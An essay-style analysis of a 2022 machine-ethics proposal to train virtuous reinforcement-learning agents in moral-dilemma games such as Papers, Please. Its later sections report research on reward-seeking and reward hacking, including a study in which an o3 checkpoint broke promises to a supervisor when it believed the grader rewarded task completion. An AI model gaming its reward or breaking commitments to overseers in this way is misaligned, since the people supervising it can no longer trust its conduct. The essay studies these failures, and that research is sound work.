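# Artificial Virtuous Agents Trained Through Games and Dilemmas: The Proposal of Vishwanath and Colleagues (2022)

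## The proposal and its case for virtue ethics

*Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) is a paper in machine ethics, the study of how to build ethical behavior or moral reasoning into machines. In it, Ajay Vishwanath, Einar Duenger Bøhn, Ole-Christoffer Granmo, Charl Maree and Christian Omlin propose to train AI agents in virtues such as honesty and compassion by having them play role-playing games full of moral dilemmas. They describe what kind of game would suit this training, with the border-control game *Papers, Please* as their main model, and which learning method could steer an agent toward virtuous actions even when other actions earn more. They did not build the game or the agent, and they report no experiment. The journal *AI and Ethics* published the paper online in December 2022. That same month, Vishwanath withdrew the copy on the preprint server arXiv because it was a revision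 uploaded prematurely, but the journal article remains published.

### Ethical theories and reinforcement learning

Most designs in machine ethics follow one of two theories. In a rule-based (deontological) design, the programmer writes down duties and prohibitions, and the machine looks up the one that applies. In a consequence-based design (utilitarianism is the best-known theory of this kind), the machine estimates the results of each available action, scores how good they are, and takes the action with the highest score. Both designs are easy to code because duties and prohibitions resemble a list of if-then statements, and choosing the highest-scoring action resembles an optimization problem.

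Virtue ethics starts from the agent's character. In the tradition that goes back to Aristotle, a virtue is a settled disposition to act and feel well in some area of life. People acquire virtues by habituation, so they become brave by repeatedly doing brave things. A virtue is also a golden mean, the right degree of a trait between two extremes, as courage is between cowardice and recklessness. The right degree varies from case to case, and finding it takes practical wisdom (*phronesis*), which is knowing from experience what a virtue requires in a particular situation. Aristotle thought young people lacked the experience to have it. The final aim is *eudaimonia*, or flourishing, which people want only for its own sake.

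Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each moment a rescue robot, an example from the paper, is in a state, which is what its sensors register, such as smoke, heat or a voice behind a door. It picks an action, such as entering or waiting, and receives a reward, a number by which the designer scores the result. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, often a probability for each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Nobody has to show the robot the right action, because it tries different actions and those that led to more reward become more likely.

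### The argument, step by step

Vishwanath and colleagues argue that no list of rules can cover every case a machine will meet, and that a machine that maximizes utility may sacrifice a few people for the good of many. They favor virtue ethics on the grounds that virtue, like a learning agent's behavior, comes from experience.

The point about rules is sound, but virtue ethics has much the same problem. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), illustrates the problem with rules through Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or to allow harm through inaction. Taken literally, that law might send robots roaming the world to prevent injuries, and a robot assistant might block any of its owner's plans that carried some risk. In virtue ethics, "be honest" likewise does not settle what to do when honesty would be cruel,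 and critics have long called the theory uncodifiable, meaning that it yields no procedure for reaching a decision. The Lund philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, replies that a character is not a decision procedure, and that a large neural network can behave in ways no rule captures even though each of its units follows a simple one. That is a good reply, but it supports neural networks more than virtue ethics. Stenseke also cites networks that learned to sort cases into permissible and impermissible with neither explicit principles nor virtues.

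The objection about sacrificing the few applies to a machine that only adds up benefits. It is weaker against the philosopher W. A. Bauer's rival design, a "two-level" utilitarian agent that combines established moral rules with a utility calculator, because those rules could include one against sacrificing people. Bauer developed the design in response to an earlier virtue-based agent by Don Howard and Ioan Muntean, and argued that it captures the most important features of theirs and adds benefits of its own. *Moral Challenges for Bauer's Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA* (2022) finds crucial problems in both models, so the dispute remains open, but Vishwanath and colleagues' objection to crude utilitarianism does not settle it in their favor. Their own approach faces a version of the same problem, since a reinforcement learner also maximizes a number. They concede that readers might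 take such models for consequentialist and write that there "needs to be something more besides the reward function". They propose affinity-based reinforcement learning, which adds a penalty for departing from a chosen pattern of actions.

The case rests mostly on the remaining point, learning. The idea comes from Berberich and Diepold (2018), who argued in *The Virtuous Machine* that Aristotelian ethics suits modern AI because both center on learning from experience. The likeness is partly literal, since a trained policy is a disposition. It determines what the agent would do in each situation, and repeated action and feedback have shaped it. It can also respond to particulars that no programmer listed. Vishwanath and colleagues also carefully draw a formal parallel between reward and flourishing. Everything else the agent does is a means to reward, just as health, money and career are means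 to flourishing.

The parallel does not extend to motive. For Aristotle, acting virtuously is part of flourishing, whereas a reward is a score that arrives after the act, and a designer could attach it to any act. If lying were rewarded, the same procedure would produce a dependable liar. Habituation can also produce vice, but a well-habituated person comes to choose the honest act for its own sake. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle*, his word for virtue, *hexis*, means an active condition that a person has to hold, and readers who take it for passive habit misread him. Nothing in the standard learning rule corresponds to coming to choose an act for its own sake. The likeness is therefore only an analogy as an account of why anyone acts on a disposition, though it is more than that as an account of how the disposition forms.

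Learning from experience is also not unique to virtue ethics. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, searched seven databases for work that joins the two fields, got 605 hits, and sorted the relevant ones by ethical theory. They list about a dozen works under consequences, a dozen under rules, thirteen under values taken from human experts, and four under virtue ethics. The count for consequences is uncertain, because most of the works name no theory and the reviewers generally put a work there if it mentioned no rules or norms. Even so, researchers had trained agents by reward under every major theory, and they had used virtue ethics least, although it supposedly fits the method best. The reviewers attribute this to the difficulty of codifying virtues.

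### What makes a virtue artificial

Vishwanath and colleagues define artificial virtues as character traits for today's AI. By their definition, an artificial virtuous agent has a stable, trained tendency to act as a named virtue requires, but it need not be conscious or have emotions. They treat each virtue as a continuous quantity whose golden mean the agent has to find. They borrow honesty (how truthful to be), perseverance (how much to compute) and optimization (how much to fine-tune) as a starting list.

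Under this definition, the rescue robot is brave if, over many fires, it goes in when the chance of saving someone justifies the risk and stays out otherwise. Whether it feels fear is irrelevant. Vishwanath and colleagues are not quite consistent on this point, since they suggest that bravery and temperance may belong to humans alone, because those virtues govern fear and anger, yet they use bravery in their own worked examples. A charitable reading is that they use the word there only for the pattern of behavior, without the feeling.

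They call such agents "explicit" ethical agents, a term from Moor, who distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent merely has effects that matter morally, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or fairness designed into it, like a cash machine that must pay out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in varied situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult does.

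The label "explicit ethical agent" follows almost by elimination. Vishwanath and colleagues do not claim that their agents are conscious, which rules out full ethical agents. Moor describes the virtue of implicit agents as "not built-in by habit" but by specific hardware or programming, which does not fit an agent that acquires its tendencies in training. He also allows that a neural network might gain ethical insight through training. But Moor's explicit agents act *from* ethics and not merely in accordance with it, while Vishwanath and colleagues say that an agent playing *Papers, Please* does not understand immigration, family, compassion or food, and does not need to. It takes in numbers and puts out numbers. Moor's earlier *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) is more accommodating. It lets an explicit agent "at least act as if it had" general principles, and grants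 that the line between implicit and explicit may sometimes be one of degree. Calling the agents explicit is defensible on the 2007 wording, but doubtful if they must act from ethics.

### Acting for the right reasons

The doubt goes back at least to Aristotle, who contrasts virtues with arts such as carpentry in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A table can be good however its maker felt about it, but a just act is done justly only if the person acts with knowledge, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from "a firm and unchangeable character". A trained policy might meet the last condition, since its tendencies stay fixed once training stops. If the *Papers, Please* agent is typical, however, a trained policy does not act with knowledge, and an agent that is honest because honesty is rewarded does not choose honest acts for their own sake.

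Moor would not be troubled by the missing consciousness, since a chess program has none and still plays excellent chess by getting the relevant information and processing it well. But the comparison assumes that ethics is like chess, which is an art in Aristotle's sense because a good move is good whoever makes it. That assumption is in dispute. The dispute also has a practical side that doesn't depend on a theory of mind, because an agent that tells the truth only for the reward has no reason to continue when a lie would bring a larger one.

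Vishwanath and colleagues agree that a virtuous agent must do the right thing for the right reasons, so they require that researchers be able to examine why the agent chose as it did. They point to methods that model cause and effect in the game, or that split the reward into parts and compare what each part contributed to a choice. Such methods could expose an agent that refuses bribes only because it gets a reward for refusing. However, finding what caused a choice does not show that the agent holds a reason for it.

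Ryan Tonkens (2012) raises a different objection in *Out of character*. Tonkens grants for the sake of argument that virtuous machines are possible, asks whether a virtuous person would make one, and concludes that doing so violates tenets of virtue ethics itself. A machine autonomous enough to be a moral agent would have some claim to respect, and giving it duties without its consent, or building it unable to refuse, may wrong it. Engineers could avoid the problem by withholding autonomy, but in Tonkens's view that abandons the goal of machine ethics. The closer a machine comes to meeting Aristotle's conditions for virtue, and so to answering the previous objection, the more this one applies. Tonkens directs it at explicit and full moral agents, not at near-term systems that are merely sensitive to ethical considerations. Vishwanath and colleagues call their agents explicit, which nominally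 puts them within its scope, but the objection hardly applies to a program that has no will to override.

They respond to all this by claiming less. They write that they have "purposely side-stepped the question of consciousness and moral agency", and the virtues they have in mind differ from human ones. They claim only functional virtue, meaning the right pattern of conduct from a stable source. Bøhn, the philosopher among them, firmly denies that this is real virtue. In the University of Agder's *skeptical about conscious machines* (2022), he compares artificial consciousness to a great actor playing Hamlet, who does not become Hamlet by playing him. In *Ex Machina*, an essay on the film of that name, he makes consciousness a requirement for being a person at all. The position is coherent, but it means that "virtuous" in the paper's title describes a performance, and that critics who insist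 on Aristotle's conditions are left without an answer.

### Stenseke's networks of virtues

The main earlier design is Stenseke's, from 2021. Stenseke cites a survey of more than fifty implementations in machine ethics that found none focused mainly on virtue. In Stenseke's design, each virtue is a separate neural network. An input network classifies the situation and passes it to the matching virtue, so a case where someone is in danger goes to courage. The courage network then picks an action. An outcome network classifies the result, and a reward system, standing in for *eudaimonia*, checks whether the agent has gained or lost some good that the designer chose, such as praise from others. A gain strengthens the virtue's tendency to act that way again, and a loss weakens it. Stenseke calls this learning process artificial *phronesis*.

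Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, tested a much reduced version. A hundred agents live on an island and cross bridges each day to look for food. They can fall in and drown, or starve. They can ask each other where the food is, call for rescue, or beg, and the agent on the receiving end decides whether to help. Courage, generosity and honesty are here single numbers between −1 and +1, not networks. Stenseke compared populations that learned from different rewards with one that did not learn, and let some agents also copy the virtues of "exemplars", agents with the same goal and a higher score. The mean death rates after 1,000 simulated days, over ten runs each, were these (standard deviations in parentheses):

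| What the agents' reward favored | Without exemplars | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no learning) | 2.45 (0.51) | – |
| Self-interest | 3.04 (0.26) | 4.08 (0.91) |
| Praise over blame | 2.22 (0.04) | 2.29 (0.08) |
| A mix of selfish and selfless ends | 1.84 (0.03) | 1.80 (0.03) |

The mixed reward clearly did best. Learning from praise barely beat no learning. Stenseke thinks this was partly because praise encouraged agents to attempt reckless rescues and give away food they needed. The selfish agents are the most revealing case for the argument from habituation, because the same training the others received successfully taught them never to share or attempt a rescue.

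The golden mean plays a smaller role in this simulation than one might expect, because only courage works by degree. When another agent asks for food or directions, an agent gives or tells the truth if its value for the relevant virtue is above zero, and refuses or lies if it is below. In a rescue, the strength of the current is a random number s between −1 and +1, and an agent makes an attempt only if its courage exceeds s. If the random draws are uniform, the attempt succeeds with probability (1 − s)/2, and if it fails both agents drown. Success saves one life and failure adds one death, so, leaving aside other possible rescuers, an attempt saves lives on average only when s is below zero. An agent with courage of exactly 0, midway between coward and daredevil, attempts exactly those rescues, as would a utilitarian counting lives.

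Stenseke anticipates the charge of "consequentialism in disguise" and answers that outcomes guide the learning while the agent's character produces the action. That distinction is real, but a consequentialist could accept it, and Stenseke measured success by the death rate, which Stenseke admits is a crude utilitarian measure. Vishwanath and colleagues go further toward meeting the charge, because they want the motivation toward virtue to come partly from outside the reward. They also want situations in which virtues conflict, which the island lacks. Stenseke tied each kind of request to one virtue, so honesty never conflicted with generosity, and acknowledges leaving such conflicts out. An immigration officer who could feed a hungry family by taking a bribe faces that conflict.

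## Why the training ground is a role-playing game

People call someone honest after seeing how they act in many situations, because one hard choice is weak evidence of character. Vishwanath and colleagues want to train and judge an artificial agent in the same way, using long sequences of everyday conflicts, such as those between an individual's goals and a group's. They hypothesize that an agent can learn to be virtuous by facing such conflicts repeatedly. They therefore set aside extreme cases such as the trolley problem, in which a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it toward one other person.

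A role-playing game fits virtue ethics well because habituation takes repetition, and an agent can find a golden mean only if the cases vary by degree. The trolley problem offers a single choice between two outcomes, so an agent trained on it would learn at most whether to pull the lever.

### Scripted and systemic games

In a scripted game, the developer writes each moral choice in advance, usually as a short list of replies in a conversation. In a systemic game, moral conflict arises from many ordinary decisions made under general rules. A linear story reaches the same ending whatever the player does, while a branching story can end in several ways.

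*Ultima IV* (1985) is a scripted game that the player wins by acting consistently on eight virtues, including compassion, honor and humility. An agent rewarded for winning would have to act virtuously, but only in the situations where the developers test for it. *Batman: The Telltale Series* is scripted and linear. The player's replies change how other characters react and how the next scenes play out, but not the ending, so an agent scored on the ending would learn nothing from its choices. *Life is Strange* lets the player rewind time and choose again. Vishwanath and colleagues think a linear, scripted game would be too straightforward for an ordinary reward-maximizing agent. They ask for a branching story with systemic choices, which *Papers, Please* has.

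### *Papers, Please*

The player is a border inspector in Arstotzka, a fictional police state of the 1980s. Formosa, Ryan and Staines (2016) describe the rules in *Papers, Please and the Systemic Approach to Engaging Ethical Expertise in Videogames*. The inspector earns $5 for each traveller processed correctly, and most days have a time limit. The first two mistakes cost only the lost pay, but later ones bring rising fines. Each night the inspector owes $20 for rent, $20 for food and $10 for heat, and these prices can go up. An inspector who misses the rent goes to prison, which ends the game. Relatives who go hungry or cold for too long fall sick and eventually die, although skipping food or heat on alternate nights is safe. The document checks become more complicated as the game goes on, which makes it harder to earn money honestly. In the later stages, the inspector can also make money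 from bribes and from kickbacks for detaining people.

These rules produce moral conflicts without mentioning morality. A man enters with valid papers and asks the inspector to let his wife through without them. Admitting her costs the inspector's own family money. The inspector can't admit everyone, and can't question travellers closely enough to find out who is lying. Formosa and colleagues conclude that there is no fair and consistent way to make exceptions across the three or four hundred travellers in a full game.

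Vishwanath and colleagues are most interested in loyalty. After about 30 entrants, a spy asks to be let in to help overthrow the regime. Admitting the spy has no immediate consequence, but such decisions later force the inspector to take sides, and they help determine the ending. Vishwanath and colleagues like this choice because the inspector's savings, family and job all affect it by then. However, Formosa and colleagues trace the loyalty theme to the interaction between the game's rules and its scripted scenes, so this main example of systemic design is partly scripted.

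Formosa and colleagues see advantages in the systemic approach. A designer who scripts choices has to write every path, so scripted games usually offer two to four options at a time and soon steer the player back to the main story. In a systemic game, the program computes consequences from general rules, which gives players finer control and lets them find strategies the designer never anticipated. Formosa and colleagues also argue that *Papers, Please* is particularly good at exercising moral sensitivity, the skill of noticing that a situation has a moral side. But players may fail to notice, because the game gives them no feedback on the morality of what they do. Systemic games also handle personal relationships poorly, because relationships are hard to reduce to rules. They mostly model money and physical objects, and in *Papers, Please* the inspector's relatives are just entries on a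 list, such as "Uncle".

The evidence that *Papers, Please* engages people morally concerns only some human players. Formosa and colleagues take as their model a "reflective" player, who considers what a move means as well as what it earns, and leave out the "reactive" player, who only optimizes. Their example of purely reactive play is a record-holding speedrunner who decided special cases in whatever way allowed the most entrants to be processed. A standard reinforcement learning agent is reactive by construction, so the evidence does not apply to it.

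One of the advantages is a handicap for a learning agent. Formosa and colleagues quote the game scholar Miguel Sicart, who favors games in which players cannot easily trace a consequence to a particular choice. That may make people reflect, but the agent must work out which of several hundred decisions led to the reward.

### The simplified game and what it leaves out

Vishwanath and colleagues sketch a small version of the game for an artificial agent. It has three states (office, restaurant and home) and eight actions: allow, deny, feed, don't feed, heat, don't heat, accept bribe and reject bribe. The bribe actions involve honesty, and the food and heat actions involve compassion.

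A reinforcement learning problem also needs transitions, which give the probability of each next state after each action, and rewards, but the sketch includes neither. Its states also contain too little information. They record where the inspector is but not the savings, the family's health, or whether anyone is offering a bribe. An agent whose state records only that it is in the office must follow the same rule whether its family is thriving or starving, so it never faces the dilemma. Vishwanath and colleagues evidently intended more detailed states, since they later imagine an agent that acts more bravely when a relative is dying than when one is sick.

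The gaps are easy to fill. This illustration uses the real game's pay and prices, but its other rules are invented. The state also records savings, any bribe on offer, and whether the family is well, sick or dead. A night with both food and heat makes the family well, and any other night moves it down a step, from well to sick or from sick to dead. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each night the family survives, and the game ends if the family dies.

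Suppose the inspector starts the day with no savings and a sick family. The first seven travellers are routine, but the eighth has invalid papers and offers $20 to get in.

| | Refuse the bribe, deny entry | Accept the bribe, allow entry |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for seven routine travellers | $35 | $35 |
| Income from the eighth | $5 | $20 |
| Rent | −$20 | −$20 |
| Left for food and heat, which cost $30 | $20 | $35 |
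| Family after the night | Dead | Well |
| Reward that night | 0, and the game ends | 1, and the game continues |

Refusing earns nothing from then on, while accepting earns at least 1 plus any reward from later nights. As the agent tries both, training makes accepting more likely. A $5 fine for admitting the traveller would not change this, because $30 would still be left.

If the family starts the same day healthy, the inspector can refuse the bribe, skip food and heat that night, save the $20 left after rent, and buy both the next night. If every day brings eight travellers, the family survives indefinitely this way, and the agent has no reason to prefer either choice. But in the real game, terrorist attacks cut some days short. If an attack closes the checkpoint after five travellers on the second day, the inspector who refused the bribe has $25 left after rent, $5 less than food and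 heat cost, and the family dies. The inspector who took the bribe has only $10 left, but that family was healthy the night before, so it just falls sick. An agent rewarded only for its family's survival therefore learns to take bribes as insurance, even on days when it could do without the money.

Compassion is too easy in this version because the agent must keep its family fed and warm to continue earning reward. It will therefore act compassionately for the same reason that it takes bribes. The sketch's definition does not cover the harder kind of compassion in *Papers, Please*, toward strangers at the window. To teach honesty, Vishwanath and colleagues rely on a penalty for departing from an honest pattern of actions, so the game would not teach it by itself.

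### Whether a rich game is hard to exploit

Vishwanath and colleagues write that the game's branching stories, systemic choices and option to redo decisions make it "difficult for an agent to hack the game", because no agent could explore every state.

This doesn't follow, because an agent can exploit a game by finding a single pattern that earns high reward, without exploring every state. The agent in the illustration can find one on its first day. Taking the bribe is the correct solution to the problem the designer set, so it isn't even a hack in the usual sense of exploiting a flaw in the scoring. If anything, rewinding makes things worse, because an agent that can return to the moment of the offer can try both answers and keep the one with the higher reward, which is the virtuous one only if the designer has rewarded virtue more. Formosa and colleagues give a good example of a rich game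 with a weak score. *Fallout 3* has a large branching story and keeps a running total of the player's good and bad deeds, but a player can make up for mass murder by giving enough bottles of water to beggars.

More variety could also have a drawback. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The intuition is that the agent practices less in each environment, so skills specific to that environment improve less, while it can practice a general strategy in all of them.

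The blog post *Physics of RL* analyzes a toy model. In each environment the expected reward is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*l*, where *p* is the probability that the model reasons about how to get reward, *s* is the reward it gets when it does, and *l* is the reward it gets when it relies on local skill, meaning skill specific to that environment. Training raises *p* when *s* is greater than *l*. If reasoning about reward transfers between environments and local skill does not, adding environments can make that reasoning dominant even if its starting probability is very low. Those are strong assumptions, and one game with many branches may not count as many environments. Honesty is also a general strategy, so varied dilemmas could favor it by the same logic, but only if honest play earned at least as much reward as the alternatives, which it doesn't in the bribery example.

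There is evidence that large language models can develop this tendency. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.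 The late version's honesty depended far more than the earlier version's on what it believed would earn reward.

This is a problem for the idea that enough dilemmas will produce a virtuous agent. As long as the reward favors honesty, an honest agent and one that only seeks reward make the same choices, so training cannot favor one over the other. Højmark and colleagues conclude that a broader range of training situations is not enough to remove reward-seeking.

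The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on the open model Olmo 3 but could not. Varied training can also spread good traits when the reward targets them directly. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. One open model, GPT-OSS-20B, improved on those traits in areas outside its training and on broader alignment tests, but results on other models were much weaker. On this evidence, what the reward favors matters more than how rich the scenarios are.

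### Where the moral meaning lies

Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge that the small agent they describe only processes numbers. They say the role-playing game is there partly to give those numbers meaning for developers, researchers and philosophers. Because the agent only processes numbers, it could not be reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues use the term, which they apply only to a model that represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about that grader.

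This concession is significant because the agent has no access to the story that makes *Papers, Please* a moral game for people. It is left with a small economic simulation. If someone renamed the family's health "battery charge" and the bribe "fast charging" but kept every number the same, the agent would learn exactly the same policy, and nobody would call it corrupt. Nothing it learned about bribes at the border would give it a reason to refuse a bribe in a different form.

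Text games put more of the story into the agent's input. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted 25 text adventures and had people label whether the player's possible actions are good or bad, whom they affect and how strongly. The researchers could then score an agent's conduct separately from its progress in the game. They also found that a language model trained on moral judgments could steer an agent away from bad actions without slowing its progress. Alexander Pan and colleagues extended this work in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023), a set of 134 choose-your-own-adventure stories labeled mostly by a language model. Agents that they trained to maximize the games' own rewards behaved less ethically than agents that chose at random. Vishwanath and colleagues' design has no moral labels like these, so the designer has to supply the moral judgment through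 the reward or the learning rule.

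## How the learning rule favors virtuous actions

In the bribery example, an agent that maximizes reward alone learns to take bribes. Vishwanath and colleagues change the learning rule rather than the reward. The affinity-based penalty pulls the agent toward a prior, the designer's chosen pattern of actions. Maree and Omlin, who also worked on this paper, had devised affinity-based learning so that people could describe an agent's character before training it. They tried it on a small navigation problem and then applied it to investment advice.

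### The formula and the investment agents

The agent adjusts its policy to maximize

J(θ) = E[R(s, a)] − λL, where L = (1/M) Σⱼ [π̄(aⱼ) − π₀(aⱼ)]²

J is the objective, the number that training increases, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the agent's neural network. R(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect from taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted. E is the average over situations sampled from a stored record of the agent's experience. In the penalty L, M is the number of possible actions, π̄(aⱼ) is how often the current policy takes action j on average, and π₀(aⱼ) is how often the agent would take that action if it followed the prior. L is therefore the mean squared difference between these two frequencies across all actions, and it is zero when they match. The regularization strength λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward.

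Earlier researchers had used similar penalties to help agents learn. For instance, a prior that gives every action the same probability makes an agent explore more. Maree and Omlin (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Your Way*, used an uneven prior to give the agent a character. Their agent had to reach a destination on a small grid, and the prior assigned a probability of 0% to turning left, 60% to going straight and 40% to turning right, on the premise that right turns are safer in traffic. With λ set to 2, the trained agent never turned left. It reached destinations on its left by making a series of right turns.

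In *Can Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Manage Prosperity Your Way?*, Maree and Omlin (2022) then trained five agents to invest 10,000 Norwegian kroner a month for 334 months, using historical prices. Every agent had the same reward, the growth of its portfolio, but each had a prior based on a different personality trait. A panel of experts had scored how well each kind of asset suits each trait.

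| Trait | Largest shares in the prior | Final portfolio (million kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Stocks 100% | 27.7 |
| Openness | Stocks 84%, luxury goods 16% | 22.4 |
| Agreeableness | Savings 44%, stocks 36% | 20.5 |
| Conscientiousness | Mortgage repayment 65%, property 28% | 18.8 |
| Neuroticism | Savings 64%, mortgage repayment 24% | 16.4 |

Buying only stocks was the most profitable strategy over this period, so the extraverted agent's prior happened to match the best policy. The other four agents ended up with 19% to 41% less. The penalty had kept them away from the policy they would have learned from reward alone, and Vishwanath and colleagues want the same effect with honesty in place of neuroticism.

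### What a bribe has to be worth

Vishwanath and colleagues suggest a prior for *Papers, Please* that favors honesty 95% of the time and loyalty 5% of the time. The following illustration simplifies this to one repeated decision, whether to accept a bribe. The prior gives rejection a 95% probability, accepting brings g more reward than rejecting, and p is the agent's probability of rejecting.

The expected gain from each offer is g(1 − p). The agent rejects too rarely by exactly as much as it accepts too often, so the mean squared gap is (p − 0.95)², and the objective is

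J = g(1 − p) − λ(p − 0.95)²

This is highest at p = 0.95 − g/(2λ), or at p = 0 if the formula gives a negative number. With λ = 5, the agent rejects 85% of bribes worth 1 and none worth 9.5 or more.

A bribe worth 10 is plausible. In the earlier example of the inspector with a sick family, refusing the bribe ended the game, while accepting it earned 1 for every night the family then survived. If each night counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, an endless run of nights is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. The penalty would therefore fail in the example that made bribery a dilemma.

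If the designer raises λ to 50, the agent rejects 85% of the bribes worth 10. But the effect of λ depends on the size of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. The designer therefore has to know how large the temptations will get to choose λ well. A very high λ also makes the agent copy the prior regardless of what it learns from the game, so it accepts 5% of bribes, as the prior does.

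### Honest on average

The penalty has a second weakness. This prior is a global affinity, which sets one pattern of actions overall, so it constrains only averages. Suppose the inspector is offered 100 bribes, 95 worth 1 and five worth 100. One agent rejects every offer with probability 0.95 and can expect to earn about 30. Another rejects all the small bribes, takes all five large ones and earns 500. Both reject 95% of bribes overall, so neither incurs a penalty, and training favors the agent that takes the large bribes.

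The investment agents behaved in this way. The conscientious agent's prior gave 65% to mortgage repayment and 28% to property, but the agent put all its money into property in the early years and turned to the mortgage later. If the penalty had applied month by month, the agent would have incurred it throughout. Maree and Omlin found instead that the penalty shrank quickly during training, because the published algorithm averages the policy's outputs over a batch of training steps before comparing them with the prior. The freedom to depart from the prior at individual steps helps an investor, who can buy each asset when it has the most time to grow, but it would also let a border inspector choose the most profitable occasions for dishonesty.

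### A prior for each situation

Vishwanath and colleagues propose a remedy, although they present it mainly as a way to make virtue depend on the situation. A state-specific affinity sets a separate pattern of actions for each kind of state. In their example, a sick relative might prompt the inspector to consider bravery 50% of the time, and a dying relative more often. For the penalty they switch to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula they print adds up terms over states but leaves out the sum over actions. With that sum restored, it is

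L = Σₛ Σₐ π(a|s) log[π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)]

where π(a|s) is the agent's probability of taking action a in state s, and π₀(a|s) is the prior's.

For a single bribe offer, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the prior probability of each action by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The probability of rejecting becomes p = 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05e^(g/λ)). With λ = 5, the two penalties compare as follows, although the same λ does not represent the same strength in both:

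| Value of the bribe (g) | Rejected under the squared penalty | Rejected under the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 94% |
| 5 | 45% | 87% |
| 10 | 0% | 72% |
| 20 | 0% | 26% |

If the state records the size of the bribe, then under the state-specific prior, refusing a hundred small bribes no longer offsets taking a large one. But the agent can still be bought. Its honesty now declines gradually as bribes get larger, and it accepts half of those worth about 15.

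A designer who wants the agent to reject every bribe, however large, can set the prior probability of rejecting to exactly 1. The KL penalty is then infinite if the agent has any chance of accepting, so no bribe can outweigh it. But this makes honesty an absolute rule, which is the kind of design Vishwanath and colleagues set out to replace.

State-specific priors bring back another difficulty with rules, because someone has to decide in advance how a virtuous agent would act in each kind of situation. The paper's case against rule-based machines was that nobody can list every situation. The designer can shorten the work by writing a general condition, such as "favor whichever option serves the virtue in question", but the program then needs a way to recognize that option. This is easy in a game that labels its options with virtues, but at Arstotzka's border it would require much of the moral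 judgment that the agent is supposed to learn.

### Combining virtues

Vishwanath and colleagues propose approximating practical wisdom by training one agent per virtue and blending their policies. Maree (2023), in *Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning*, writes the blend as π* = ω₁(t)π¹ + ω₂(t)π² + …, where each π on the right is the policy of one prototype agent and each ω is its weight, which can change over time. A delivery agent could give more weight to safety during rush hour and more to efficiency at other times. For the virtuous agent, Vishwanath and colleagues suggest a decision tree that sets the weights based on the state of the game. Alternatively, they suggest specifying the mixture directly in a state-specific prior instead of blending policies.

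Blending worked well for investments. Maree combined the five personality agents to suit four real bank customers, and the blended portfolios reached 21 to 24 million kroner. A separate network learned to adjust the weights as a customer's spending habits changed.

This success may not carry over to virtues. An investment agent's action is a way of dividing money, so the average of two actions is also a reasonable action, such as putting half in stocks and half in savings. But an inspector must either accept a bribe or reject it. If an honest agent rejects 95% of bribes and a compassionate one, thinking of its family, rejects 20%, an equal blend rejects 57.5%. The blend settles the conflict between honesty and compassion at random, whereas a wise inspector would look for a reason to favor one of them in this case, or for another way to feed the family.

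The other problem is how to set the weights. Maree used a network to estimate customers' personalities from their spending records, and trained the blends to raise a "satisfaction index" that scored how well a portfolio suited its owner. Nobody has a comparable record of how much honesty and how much compassion each situation deserves. A decision tree would have to learn its weights from some score or set of examples, and the practical wisdom would come from whoever supplied them.

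### Whether the agent is still a utilitarian

Vishwanath and colleagues write that their agent becomes "virtuous rather than utilitarian" because it no longer depends on reward alone. But it still maximizes one number, J, and λ sets the rate at which training trades honesty against money. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, likewise ask whether affinity-based methods can avoid reducing all ethical guidance to a single scalar reward. The designer also supplies the prior, and if it accepted 95% of bribes, the same method would train a corrupt inspector just as effectively.

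"Utilitarian" is nevertheless the wrong word for this agent. A utilitarian judges an act by its results, but L depends only on how often the agent performs the act, so an agent that forgoes reward to stay close to the prior is giving weight to something other than results. This does not make the agent virtuous, because a rule-based theory also counts some types of act as bad whatever their results. A penalty with a finite λ resembles a rule that the agent may break when the reward is large enough.

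The best reply to the charge that the agent maximizes reward is that the prior acts as a role model. In *Fog of Love*, Vishwanath and Omlin (2026) concede that basic reinforcement learning is "purely utilitarian", and compare the prior to the parents and teachers whom a young person imitates. On this view, the designer's choice of prior is not an objection, because children do not choose their first examples either. The prior also becomes a source of good conduct separate from reward, as Vishwanath and colleagues wanted.

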